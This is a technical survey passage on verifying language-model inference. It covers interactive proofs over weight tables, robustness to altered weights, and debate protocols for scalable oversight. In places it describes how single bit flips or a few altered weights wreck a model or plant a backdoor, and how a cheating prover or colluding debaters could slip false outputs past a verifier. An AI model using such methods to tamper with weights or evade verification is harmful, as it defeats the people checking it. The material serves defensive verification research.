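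For a language model with 5,000 levels of gates and 45-bit labels, there are up to 675,000 rounds. For ε = 1 per cent, the explicit formula in the paper allows for a loss of about 62 bits of precision per round, or 42 million bits in total. Multiplying one 16-bit weight by a 42-million-bit number takes about as much work as 2.6 million 16-bit multiplications, so the verifier would save nothing until a batch contained millions of tokens. The formula gives a sufficient precision, but nobody has shown that so much is necessary, so a better analysis could reduce it.

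Because Δ₀ is so small, an honest provider could not rely on the verifier accepting the output of an ordinary 16-bit run, which differs from the exact result by far more than 2<sup>−42,000,000</sup>. The provider would have to run the network again at very high precision, prove that result, and let the customer compare it with the ordinary output. The comparison needs a tolerance for rounding, and a network that takes less compute would also pass if its outputs stayed within that tolerance.

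The network would have to meet two further conditions:

- The circuit can only add and multiply. Exponentials, divisions and square roots, which language models use in attention and normalisation, need polynomial approximations that are accurate over the whole range of values that can occur.
- The parties need a public bound on the size of every gate value, for all permitted inputs. If no weight exceeds 1, a matrix with 4,096 columns can increase the largest possible value by a factor of 2<sup>12</sup>. After four such matrices in each of 36 layers, the worst case is 2<sup>1,728</sup>, which would add about 9 million bits to the precision. Normalisation keeps the values in real networks far smaller, but someone has to prove a bound that takes it into account.

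The protocol also requires a bound on the coefficients of the wiring extensions. The standard extensions satisfy this automatically, with a bound of S.

For now, the result is more useful as a proof that delegation with approximate arithmetic is possible than as a way to check a large language model. It suits shallow computations better, because the required precision stays manageable. Someone who wants to check a deep network by reading its weights should use exact arithmetic and state the claim about an integer version of the network.

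### When to read the weights

This remedy requires a verifier who is allowed to hold the weights, such as a customer who pays a provider to run a model with public weights, or an auditor given a copy by the developer. The verifier computes with its own copy, so it knows which network the claim concerns, and soundness needs no cryptographic assumption. A developer who keeps its weights secret from customers cannot offer them this kind of proof directly. An auditor with the weights could prepare sets of challenges for those customers, but the customers would have to trust the auditor to compute the values correctly and keep them from the provider.

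The batch must also be large for checking a proof to save much time. On a processor that performs 100 billion operations per second, repeating the run on one text of 2,048 tokens takes about five and a half minutes, while checking a proof takes about two seconds. For a ten-token reply to a short question, the customer would save little or no time by checking a proof instead of running the network. Each new execution also needs another pass over the weights or a fresh set of stored values. A customer with many small, separate claims would do better with a commitment, a form of public preprocessing that remains usable after the prover has seen it.

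## Giving a single prover's verifier query access to the raw weights

A verifier that reads all of W takes at least 8 billion steps for each proof. It might do less work by looking up only the entries it needs. The circuit would then get each weight through an oracle gate, which sends an address to the table of weights. The circuit's own description would contain only the architecture, so it is uniform whatever the weights are. The difficulty is catching a false claim with few lookups.

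### What a verifier misses when it skips a weight

Suppose the verifier's only information about W comes from its lookups and the prover's messages. In the 2 × 2 example, W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input (5, 6) gives the output (17, 39). Let W′ be the same table with 5 in place of 4, so that the correct output for this input is (17, 45). A prover can claim that W′ gives (17, 39) and send the same messages that an honest prover would send for W. If the verifier never looks up the last entry, it gets the same information in both cases and accepts the false claim.

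Suppose changing any one of the N weights in a larger table would change the output, and the verifier looks up at most q of them. The probabilities of looking up each entry add up to at most q, so at least one entry has a probability of at most q/N. If the true table differs from W only in that entry, the verifier has at most a q/N chance of catching a prover that claims W's output. With ten million lookups among 8 billion weights, that chance is at most 1 in 800. Catching the false claim half the time takes at least 4 billion lookups.

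Limiting the prover's computing power does not help, because changing one entry is enough to produce a suitable second table, and the cheating prover then only has to run the honest prover's program on W.

The argument assumes that every weight affects whether the claim is true. This is realistic if the claim states the network's scores exactly, because in exact arithmetic, changing a weight changes its layer's output whenever the weight multiplies a non-zero value. If the claim names only the highest-scoring token, many changes to a single weight don't affect whether the claim is true.

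### Algebraic proofs need values that the table does not hold

The sum-check protocol lets the verifier avoid evaluating most of an ordinary circuit, but it fails at the last step if the verifier has only a raw weight table. In the 2 × 2 example, the verifier needed W̃(3, 4), but the table has entries only at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the verifier would have to look up all four weights to compute the value.

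A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties and the computation have access to the same black-box oracle. The GKR theorem does not relativise, and Chen and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE doesn't either. IP = PSPACE, the best-known theorem about interactive proofs, states that they exist for exactly the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Both proofs evaluate polynomials at points where an oracle has no values. Filling in arbitrary answers there would not help, because the method works only if all the answers lie on one low-degree polynomial.

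### The theorem of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan

A protocol that avoids polynomials might still do better. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no succinct argument in the random oracle model (ROM) can handle every computation that queries the oracle. Succinct arguments such as Micali's construction do exist in this model for computations that don't query the oracle.

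For any time bound t, some problem can be solved in about t steps with a random oracle, but no argument for it lets the verifier make only a vanishing fraction of t oracle queries. This holds even if the parties interact, soundness is only computational, and the verifier may do much more than t steps of other work. In their slides, Barbara and colleagues compare this with the trivial method, in which the verifier ignores the prover and makes all t queries itself; a prover can reduce that number by at most a constant factor.

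The hard problem is to check parities. The input x determines t queries, which are split into equal blocks, and the claim y gives one bit for each block. That bit should be 1 if an odd number of the answers in the block begin with 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the answers in two blocks have first bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0, the correct y is (1, 0). Flipping any one of these eight bits makes this y wrong.

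The proof turns the unread-entry argument into a statement about random oracles:

1. Take a random oracle f and flip the first bit of one of the t relevant answers, chosen at random. The result, f′, is also a uniformly random oracle, because flipping the same bit again restores f.
2. The correct y for f is a false claim about f′.
3. A cheating prover with access to f′ runs the honest prover's program, but flips that one answer back whenever the program asks for it. It therefore produces a valid proof for f.
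4. The verifier queries f′ and can notice the difference only if it asks for the flipped answer.

Suppose the verifier makes v queries and the honest prover fails with probability α. For any threshold p, the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at least

(1 − α) · (1 − v/(pt)) · (1 − p)

If the honest prover never fails, v is 1 per cent of t, and p is 1/10, this bound is 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, so the verifier accepts a false claim at least 81 per cent of the time. The cheating prover makes only t more queries than the honest one, so a cryptographic assumption that limits the prover's computing power does not stop it.

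Barbara and colleagues also cover claims that some hidden data exist, such as a list of t bits that passes a test involving the oracle. To prove such a claim, the prover must send on the order of t bits, even if the verifier can make far more than t queries.

### How much of this applies to a finite weight table

The theorem limits the number of queries but doesn't limit computation. A network's circuit can look up each weight once and use it for all 2,048 tokens, so the running example has 8 billion lookups but 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations. The 200-fold saving for a verifier that reads every weight is therefore consistent with the theorem.

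A random oracle also has infinitely many entries, whereas someone can read a finite table in advance. The proof requires the verifier to have the same information about f and f′ until it queries the flipped position. A verifier that has already read W and stored W̃(3, 4) has different information about the original and altered tables, because changing any one weight would change the stored value. A trusted hash of W has a similar effect. The limit therefore applies to a verifier that learns about the table only through lookups, not to one that also holds a trustworthy digest.

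Trained weights are not random either. According to the slides by Barbara and colleagues, an oracle that is easy to learn does not rule out succinct arguments, because the parties can learn it and then use an ordinary succinct argument. They leave open exactly which oracles do rule them out. Learning the weights W from a few lookups would mean finding a short description of W, and nobody knows one for a large trained network.

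The unread-entry argument needs neither randomness nor an infinite table, so it applies directly to W. But it needs a claim whose truth depends on single weights. Unlike a parity, which changes whenever one bit flips, a network's highest-scoring token might stay the same after many changes to W.

### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues use this possibility to avoid the limit. They call a computation ε-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same when an adversary changes at most εℓ of the oracle's answers, where ℓ is the number of queries the circuit makes. If a changed answer leads the circuit to make a different query later, a correct answer to that query does not count as a change.

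In a majority vote where 700 of 1,000 answers are "yes", an adversary can change 199 of them and still leave a majority of 501. If only 501 are "yes", one change removes the majority. The definition requires robustness on every input, so a majority vote does not satisfy it. However, the soundness proof uses robustness only on the input in question, so a vote with a clear margin is safe. The same reasoning applies to a claim that a judge model rates at least 95 per cent of replies as harmless. If the true figure is 90 per cent, changing 1 per cent of the verdicts cannot make the claim true.

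The main tool is an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long input. Because it reads so little, it has to reject only inputs that are far from every valid one, meaning that at least a fraction ε of the entries would have to change to make the input valid. For example, any list of a million bits is at most one bit away from having an even number of 1s, so a proof of proximity is useless for checking parity. But if 40 per cent of the bits are 1s, 100,000 bits would have to change for at least half to be 1s, so a verifier with ε = 0.1 must reject a claim that at least half are.

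Robustness guarantees this distance for a weight table. If the true weights give one output, any list of weights that gives a different output must differ from them in more than a fraction ε of its entries. When the circuit makes all its queries without depending on earlier answers, the protocol has three steps:

1. The parties run a proof of proximity for the claim that the rest of the circuit gives output y when it receives a certain list of addresses and weights. At the end, the verifier has a small set of positions to check.
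2. The prover sends the addresses and weights at those positions, and the verifier looks up each weight in the real table.
3. The parties use the GKR protocol to prove that the circuit does ask for those addresses on this input.

A dense network uses all its weights for every token and reads them at addresses that the architecture fixes in advance. Its queries are therefore non-adaptive, and the verifier can work out the addresses itself. A mixture-of-experts network has several alternative blocks of weights in a layer, and a small component called a router selects which blocks each token uses. The addresses then depend on values computed from earlier weights, so the queries are adaptive. A circuit that reads every block and ignores the ones the router did not select would make the queries non-adaptive again, but it would need more of them.

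### Checksums for adaptive queries

With adaptive queries, the prover must also justify the addresses at each level, which depend on the weights from earlier levels. Chen and colleagues use another proof of proximity for each level, but this creates a new problem because an intermediate address may not be robust even when the final output is. Two slightly different lists of weights could then lead to different addresses, and a cheating prover could choose whichever list suits it after seeing the verifier's queries.

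The prover therefore begins by sending a checksum of each level's list. Any two different lists that are close to the true one have different checksums, so a checksum and a proof of closeness together determine a single list. For lists of four numbers with at most one changed entry, the checksum can consist of the plain sum and a weighted sum, in which each entry is multiplied by its position. If the true list is (1, 2, 3, 4), the altered lists (2, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 3, 4) both have the plain sum 11, but their weighted sums are 31 and 32. Chen and colleagues use Reed–Solomon codes, which do the same for longer lists and more changes. A checksum that handles up to ρ changed entries contains 2ρ field elements.

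### Spot checks with a hash tree

If soundness against polynomial-time provers is enough, Chen and colleagues have a much more efficient interactive argument. It uses a hash tree, which is built by hashing the entries of a list, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one short value, the root, remains. To prove one entry's value, the prover sends the hashes that connect that entry to the root, about 33 for a list of 8 billion entries.

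1. The prover runs the computation, records every query and answer in a list, and sends the root of the list's hash tree.
2. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a list with this root, and that the circuit makes these queries and accepts if it receives these answers.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random. The prover opens them, and the verifier compares each answer with the oracle.

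The table gives the costs of all three protocols, omitting logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the security level or query length. The interactive proofs have a soundness error of 2<sup>−σ</sup>, and the argument has an error of at most 1/2 per run.

| Theorem | Sound against | Verifier's lookups | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1: proof, non-adaptive queries | every prover | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
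| 4.5: proof, adaptive queries on d levels | every prover | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| 4.10: argument, adaptive queries | polynomial-time provers | 2/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |

All three theorems require a log-space uniform oracle circuit, and the architecture satisfies this condition. Chen and colleagues also give an argument that does not need robustness, but it is for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, and a raw weight table is not one.

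### The case of ε = 0.001

With ε = 0.001, the argument takes 2,000 lookups. If more than 0.1 per cent of the listed weights are false, the probability that all 2,000 checks miss them is at most 0.999<sup>2,000</sup>, or about 13.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues round the overall error up to 1/2, which also covers the small chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. Twenty runs in sequence reduce this bound to below one in a million and take 40,000 lookups, compared with 8 billion to read all of W.

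But these checks only limit how many weights are false. A prover that changes a single weight has a one in four million chance of being caught in a run. The protocol is sound only if altering any 8 million weights, 0.1 per cent of the table, cannot change the output.

The interactive proof is less attractive at this setting. With D = 5,000, εℓD is 4 × 10<sup>10</sup>, five times the work of reading every weight once. A smaller ε reduces this term but requires more lookups. The two are equal when ε is about 1.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, for a total of about 13 million steps, not counting the factors that the table omits. The network would then have to tolerate any change to about 1,300 of its 8 billion weights, a far weaker condition than tolerating 8 million changes.

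### Single weights that ruin a language model

Chen and colleagues leave open which real tasks are robust. Even the weaker condition looks doubtful for a network's weights, because the definition lets the adversary replace a weight with any value the format allows. The largest bfloat16 number is about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and one such weight, multiplied by almost any non-zero value, would swamp the other terms in its sum. A circuit could prevent this by rejecting weights outside a public range, so the harder test is whether networks tolerate replacement weights within that range.

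Setting a single weight to zero makes some models fail. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested positions that Yu and colleagues had identified as "super weights". They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. They also measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

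| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09; 47,951 | 60.6%; 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59; 42,024 | 73.3%; 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48; 3,543 | 81.9%; 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08; infinite | 80.3%; 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44; infinite | 80.8%; 25.1% |

Llama-3-8B is about the size of the running example, and three weights are 0.00000004 per cent of its table. Subramanian and colleagues also set the two largest weights to zero in five other models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and found no measurable effect. This shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, but not that these models have no critical weights. Yu and colleagues had used a better method, searching for weights that cause unusually large values inside the network.

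Research on bit-flip attacks, in which an attacker corrupts a model's weights in computer memory, supports the same conclusion. *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack that flips a single bit. In tests, it reduced the accuracy of Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models on two standard benchmarks to below the level of guessing. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a range check would not have caught it. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an attack in which three flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B from 67.3 per cent to zero. Disabling whole neurons, each of which involves many weights, has a similar effect. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling three of more than 1.1 billion neurons made a model with 72 billion weights collapse.

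Models differ in how vulnerable they are to single-bit flips. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, used each of five search methods to pick 64 bits in each of three models, then flipped the bits one at a time. In Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 bits from one method each cut accuracy on exam questions by at least half. The same method found no damaging bits in Gemma-2-2B, but another found three that each cut its accuracy by at least half. An attacker doesn't need the target's exact weights, because bits chosen on a public language model also damaged image-and-text models built on it when flipped at the same positions.

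### Random damage and pruning

Networks tolerate random damage much better. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped each bit of the 8-bit weights in OPT-125M, a small language model, with probability 0.0003. This changes about 0.24 per cent of the weights, more than twice the fraction in the ε = 0.001 example. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst case.

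Liu and Chen traced some of these failures to single bits. The affected weights all multiplied the same internal value, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in a weight is multiplied by the value the weight acts on, so the same error does about 30 times as much damage in these weights.

Networks appear to be even more tolerant of pruning, which sets some weights to zero so that the network runs more efficiently. Subramanian and colleagues cite a finding that 30 to 50 per cent of a model's weights can be removed without retraining. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), the larger models kept their performance on some tasks until pruning reached 50 to 60 per cent, but question answering collapsed in almost every model beyond 40 to 50 per cent.

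These results depend on which parts the researchers remove. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports that OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 18.39 after a method called Wanda removed half its weights, but 1,818 after removal of the half with the smallest magnitudes. *GatePrune* (2025) reports that perplexity stayed below 7 even after the removal of 16 carefully chosen attention layers, but rose into the hundreds or thousands when layers were removed at random.

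A change in a model's answers may also not show up in its perplexity. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) pruned GPT-2 and tested whether it could complete sentences with the correct name out of two. With 30 per cent of its neurons removed by magnitude, it was right only 17.7 per cent of the time, much worse than guessing. Yet its perplexity was 74.6, better than the 140.1 of a version with attention heads removed at random.

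### Why only worst-case tolerance counts

A cheating prover chooses which weights to falsify, and it knows the network, the text and the output it wants. If 26 of 500 random sets of changes ruin a model, the prover can use one of those 26. Pruning studies are even less relevant, because pruning aims to remove the weights that matter least. The verifier's random checks cannot correct for a prover that targets critical weights, because they are no more likely to land on those weights than on harmless ones.

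Small changes can steer a model as well as ruin it, so a customer may not notice them without a proof. Subramanian and colleagues trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights of OLMo-1B, about 0.0003 per cent of the total, and raised its accuracy on ARC-Easy from 60.65 to 64.18 per cent. This was a single run, but it suggests that a few thousand changes can teach a model new behaviour. With ε = 0.001, a prover could change 1.28 million weights of that model. Liu and Chen also cite an attack that plants a backdoor by flipping one bit, and another that manipulates the tools an AI agent uses.

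Liu and Chen's own defence might make a network sturdier. It rotates each layer's inputs and weights together, which leaves their product unchanged in exact arithmetic but spreads unusually large values over many channels. Reproducing particular one-bit failures then took thousands of bit changes. That is above the 1,300 weights in the balanced setting, but it applies only to recreating known failures, and other attacks might need fewer changes. The rotated weights also form a different table, so the provider's claim would have to be about that table. Worst-case tolerance can't be established by trying every combination of weights, because 8 billion weights form 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs alone.

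Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make some tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. Copying each weight does not achieve this. If the table holds r copies of each of the N weights and the circuit takes the majority, an adversary must change about r/2 copies to alter one weight. The table has rN entries, so this is about 1/(2N) of them, however large r is. With 8 billion weights, one of them critical, ε would have to be below about 6 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, and 2/ε would exceed 32 billion lookups, four times as many as reading the original table. Better protection requires a code that spreads each weight over much of the table, but the verifier would then query an encoded copy instead of the raw weights.

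## Using two competing provers with query access

A verifier that looks up only a few of a network's weights is likely to miss the one that matters, but a second prover that also has the weights can tell it where to look. In the 2 × 2 example, suppose the table has 5 in place of 4, so the input (5, 6) gives (17, 45). Prover A falsely claims (17, 39), and prover B objects that the second number should be 45. A must then give the two products that add up to 39, and claims they are 15 and 24. B accepts the 15 but disputes the 24. The verifier looks up the last weight, finds 5 and computes 5 · 6 = 30, so A loses.

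Researchers call this kind of protocol a debate. The verifier reads only one of the four weights in this example, and would still read only one if there were 8 billion. No step relies on a pattern in the weights, so debate does not need a short description of them. Unlike sum-check, which ends at a random point, a debate ends at an address in the table, so it does not need an encoded copy of the weights either.

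The limit that Barbara and colleagues proved for a single prover does not apply to debate. Their hard case was the parity of many oracle answers. If A misstates the parity of a million bits, A must also misstate the parity of one of the two halves. After 20 halvings, the lie concerns a single bit, which the verifier can look up.

### The doubly efficient debate theorem

The original theory of debate gave both provers unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest prover does little more work than the computation itself requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

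They model the computation as an oracle Turing machine M, a program that can write down a question of l bits and receive a one-bit answer from an oracle in a single step. The provers and the verifier all know M's code and the input, and all can query the oracle. A claims that M outputs 1, and B denies it. If M takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, they can settle the dispute by halving:

1. A states M's configuration halfway through the disputed stretch of the run.
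2. B says which half contains an error, and that half becomes the disputed stretch.
3. After about log₂ T rounds, only one step remains. The verifier carries it out, querying the oracle if the step requires it.

The honest prover always wins. If A's claim is false, at least one half contains an error, and an honest B can find it by running M. If the claim is true, A can defend whichever half B picks.

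In this version, the verifier must check a full configuration in every round. With cross-examination, A instead writes out a transcript of all T steps, B points to a wrong one, and the verifier reads only the entries that step depends on. A must not be able to adapt the transcript to B's objection. If A is a language model, the verifier can ensure this by questioning a separate copy that has not seen the rest of the debate.

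| Protocol | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time | Verifier's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Cross-examination, random oracle | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The table omits constant factors. K measures how sensitive the computation is to the oracle's probabilities.

### Architecture in the code, weights in the oracle

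M is one program for all input lengths, so the theorem still assumes uniformity, but only for the code. The oracle can be any function from l-bit strings to single bits, even one that no rule describes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mainly have human judgement in mind, but they also mention search results, sensor data and replies from other software.

A weight table fits this definition, so the oracle can hold the learned data while M's code contains only the architecture. In the running example, each query sends a 37-bit address and returns one bit, so reading a 16-bit weight takes 16 queries. The theorem assumes the oracle's answers are correct, so the verifier needs a trusted copy of the table or some way to check the entries it looks up.

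A later result also covers circuits that no short program can write out. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any Boolean circuit with s gates, uniform or not, the verifier needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the input and the provers' messages. However, the verifier must also know the circuit, which this count leaves out. For an irregular circuit, the verifier would need to look up the disputed gate in a trusted list.

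### Finding one wrong multiplication

The running example has about 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations. The base-2 logarithm of this number is 44.9, so 45 halvings are enough to find a wrong operation.

The architecture determines which weight the verifier then reads. Suppose the program goes through the weights in table order and applies each one to all 2,048 tokens, with one multiplication and one addition per token, so each weight accounts for 4,096 operations. If the dispute ends at operation 20,000,000,000,001, dividing by 4,096 and rounding up gives weight number 4,882,812,501, which the program is multiplying by a value from the first token. The provers already agree on that value, so the verifier looks up the weight, multiplies and compares. If the dispute ends at an addition or an attention product, the verifier doesn't need to look up a weight.

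Halving still requires a lot of reading. With the 134 million bits of memory assumed earlier, 45 configurations contain 6 billion bits, so checking them takes about as many steps as reading the 8 billion weights. With cross-examination, l log T is only about 1,700. But at 16 bits per entry, the transcript would fill 66 terabytes, and someone has to store it or be able to recompute any part of it.

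The verifier also reads few bits. If each operation takes 1,000 Boolean gates, the circuit has 3.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> gates and the verifier reads at most 58 bits. It needs at least 37 reads if every one of the 128 billion bits of W can affect the result, because it must then be able to reach all of them. A verifier that reads r bits, choosing each position based on the earlier answers, can reach at most about 2<sup>r</sup> different positions over all possible debates.

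### Supplying the value that a single prover could not prove

Halving can also repair the GKR protocol when the verifier has only the raw table. At the end of the 2 × 2 proof, the verifier needed W̃(3, 4), which is 6 · 1 − 8 · 2 − 9 · 3 + 12 · 4 = 11, and a cheating prover could report 46 instead. With a second prover, the verifier can ask the first to split its total. Suppose the first prover says that the top row contributes −10 and the bottom row 56. The second prover disputes the bottom row, so the first splits 56 into −27 and 83, and the second disputes the 83. The verifier looks up the last weight, 4, finds that the term is 12 · 4 = 48, and rejects.

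*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) calls this method a certifiable sum. It checks a sum over 2<sup>d</sup> terms in d rounds, with one query for each prover's claim. For 8 billion weights, it needs 33 rounds and two queries. The paper uses the method to choose the more accurate of two black-box models with a single query to the ground truth. But in the worst case, the provers must evaluate the models on an exponential number of inputs.

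### Disputes between real providers

Computer scientists have long outsourced computation to competing provers, a method called refereed delegation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to neural networks. The provers send hashes of their intermediate results, and the referee looks for the first difference. This narrows the dispute to one training or inference step, then to one operator in the network, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee runs only that operator, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If the provers disagree about a weight, the honest one can prove the correct value with a hash tree. The hashes keep the messages short, but they make soundness depend on a cryptographic assumption.

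Two honest providers must get identical results, or they will appear to be in dispute. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic does not ensure this, because the result depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10<sup>8</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>8</sup> gives 0, while (10<sup>8</sup> − 10<sup>8</sup>) + 1 gives 1. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes different graphics processors use the same order. It roughly doubled the running time of a model with 8 billion weights, and it supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single processor.

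### Oracles that answer at random

A weight table always gives the same answer to the same query, so the deterministic protocols apply to it without any stability condition. They work even for a network whose output depends on a single critical weight. Human raters and models that sample their replies can give different answers to the same query, so the theorem needs a stability condition for them.

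Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a computation K-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's answer probabilities by at most δ changes the probability that M outputs 1 by less than Kδ. A program that picks one passage of a contract at random and asks whether it is acceptable has a K of about 1. A program that requires approval of all 1,000 passages is far more sensitive. If each passage's probability of approval falls from 1 to 0.999, the probability that all of them are approved falls from 1 to about 0.37, so K is at least 632. K² is then at least about 400,000, and asking about all 1,000 passages would take fewer queries.

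In the protocol for random oracles, A states the probability of each answer, and the provers jointly generate a random number that selects one. B can stop at a step where the stated probability looks wrong. The verifier then estimates the true probability by asking the oracle that question many times. The honest prover wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the protocol can increase this probability. The number of queries does not grow with T, but it is about 20 million even for K = 1 with the constants in the paper's proof.

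### Must a proof relativise to matter for AI safety?

The halving argument relativises, because it treats an oracle query as one more step that the verifier can check. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute as saying that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The team's reason is that humans act as oracles. We can ask people questions, but we cannot write out their judgement as a circuit or evaluate it at a point of a finite field.

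The team presents the rule only as a heuristic, partly because it has no exact definition of a non-relativising result. It also accepts that someone may find a useful exception, since non-relativising methods are often stronger. The rule applies when the judge is something like a human. A verifier with an exact test, such as the one for greatest common divisors, can use other techniques. Relativising is also not sufficient, because an oracle for human judgement captures the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the AI systems in the debate.

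The reason behind the heuristic does not apply to a weight table W, because anyone who holds W can compute its multilinear extension W̃ at any point, which nobody can do for a person's judgement. A proof that fails for arbitrary oracles may therefore still be useful for checking a network's execution.

### The assumption of an honest and able opponent

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes the two provers have equal abilities and proper incentives, and that one of them is truthful. They worry most about the last assumption, which depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. That may not be true in a given setting.

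The assumption about ability is mild for a network's execution. The honest prover has to run the network and compare intermediate values, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But it needs all the weights. If a developer keeps its weights secret, no outside rival can play B, and the customer would need an auditor with access to the weights and enough hardware to run the network.

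The more serious assumption is that at least one provider is honest. If both lie in the same way, the verifier sees no dispute and accepts a false output, whereas a single-prover proof would still protect the verifier. Arun and colleagues note that providers may collude or suffer the same fault, for example because they use the same data centre. Paying providers to expose false claims can help. Canetti and colleagues report that one refereed protocol is already used commercially with such incentives.

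### When neither prover can find the flaw

If a claim about a network's execution is false, an honest prover can always find an incorrect step by repeating the run. This may not be possible for claims that call for judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) considers problems that an AI system can solve quickly by methods that humans cannot follow. A solution whose steps humans can judge may exist but be too long to write out. The debaters must then break the problem into smaller claims without working through all of them, and a dishonest debater can choose claims that hide the error from both sides.

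Testing whether a number is prime gives an example. Suppose A claims that 91 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. B can find the factor 7 and dispute the second range. Another test shows that 91 is not prime without revealing a factor. Dividing 2<sup>p−1</sup> by an odd prime p always leaves remainder 1, but dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64. If the number is instead a product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each, both debaters can still tell that A is wrong, but neither can say which range contains a factor. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

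B could respond by testing A on a similar number whose factors B knows. If A also claims that this number has no factors, B can expose the lie. But B must be able to create test problems that A cannot distinguish from the real ones, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives examples based on hash functions where this is too hard.

The doubly efficient protocols avoid obfuscation because the honest prover can carry out every step of M. This assumption is reasonable when M runs a network, but strong when M stands for all the human judgements needed to evaluate a long plan.

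### Uniformity in prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. The prover splits a claim into q smaller claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for their answers. The prover then picks one claim to examine further and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover gains little from hiding it.

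For any prover strategy, the theorem guarantees a good estimator with a circuit of size about

q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d² / η²

where n is the input length, d is the number of levels of splitting, and η is the extra reward that a dishonest prover may still gain on average. Each gate may call the prover's whole network as a single step, so the size does not depend on the number of weights. The factor q · 2<sup>3q</sup> is 128 for q = 2 but about 10 billion for q = 10, so each split must be narrow.

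This small circuit is not uniform, however. The proof constructs it by repeatedly correcting the estimator against the true answers, and the paper says this procedure "cannot be run" because finding those answers takes exponential computing power. The theorem therefore shows that a good estimator exists but does not give a short program that produces one for every input length. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, suggests that exponential time is probably necessary and asks for a proof or counterexample.

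An honest prover also needs a stable way to split the claim. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, a majority vote in which two thirds of the studies agree has ρ = 4. Soundness does not require stability, but without it the protocol may reject a true claim. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability, so citations should refer to that version.

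Splitting a network's run into halves satisfies the condition only with ρ = 2, because an error in either half makes the result wrong. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, or about 1 in 70 trillion for 45 levels. That is too small to be useful for training, so the doubly efficient protocols are better for checking a network's execution.

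## Replacing the weights with an encoded copy or a commitment

When the GKR protocol runs on a trained network, the only number the verifier cannot get quickly is the value of the weights' multilinear extension W̃ at a random point. If a trusted oracle returned this value for any point, the verifier could treat the weights as input to a uniform circuit and compute only the text's part of the final check itself. In the running example, the verifier would need about ten million steps instead of 8 billion, and the proof would remain sound against every prover.

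One query is enough because changing any weight changes the extension at almost every point of a large field, whereas a single lookup in the raw table would almost certainly miss the change.

No one could store a table of all the answers such an oracle might give. For W̃, which has 33 variables over a field of 2<sup>61</sup> elements, the table would have 2<sup>2,013</sup> entries, and even an encoding in one variable would need 2<sup>61</sup>. The oracle must instead hold W and compute each answer, which takes about 8 billion steps. The verifier avoids this work only if another party does it and the verifier can rely on that party's answers.

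### Holographic proofs

Babai, Fortnow and colleagues developed the use of encoded inputs in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991), and their method became known as holographic proofs. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Holographic proof* describes a way to write any proof or record of a computation so that checking a negligible fraction of the bits reveals an essential error.

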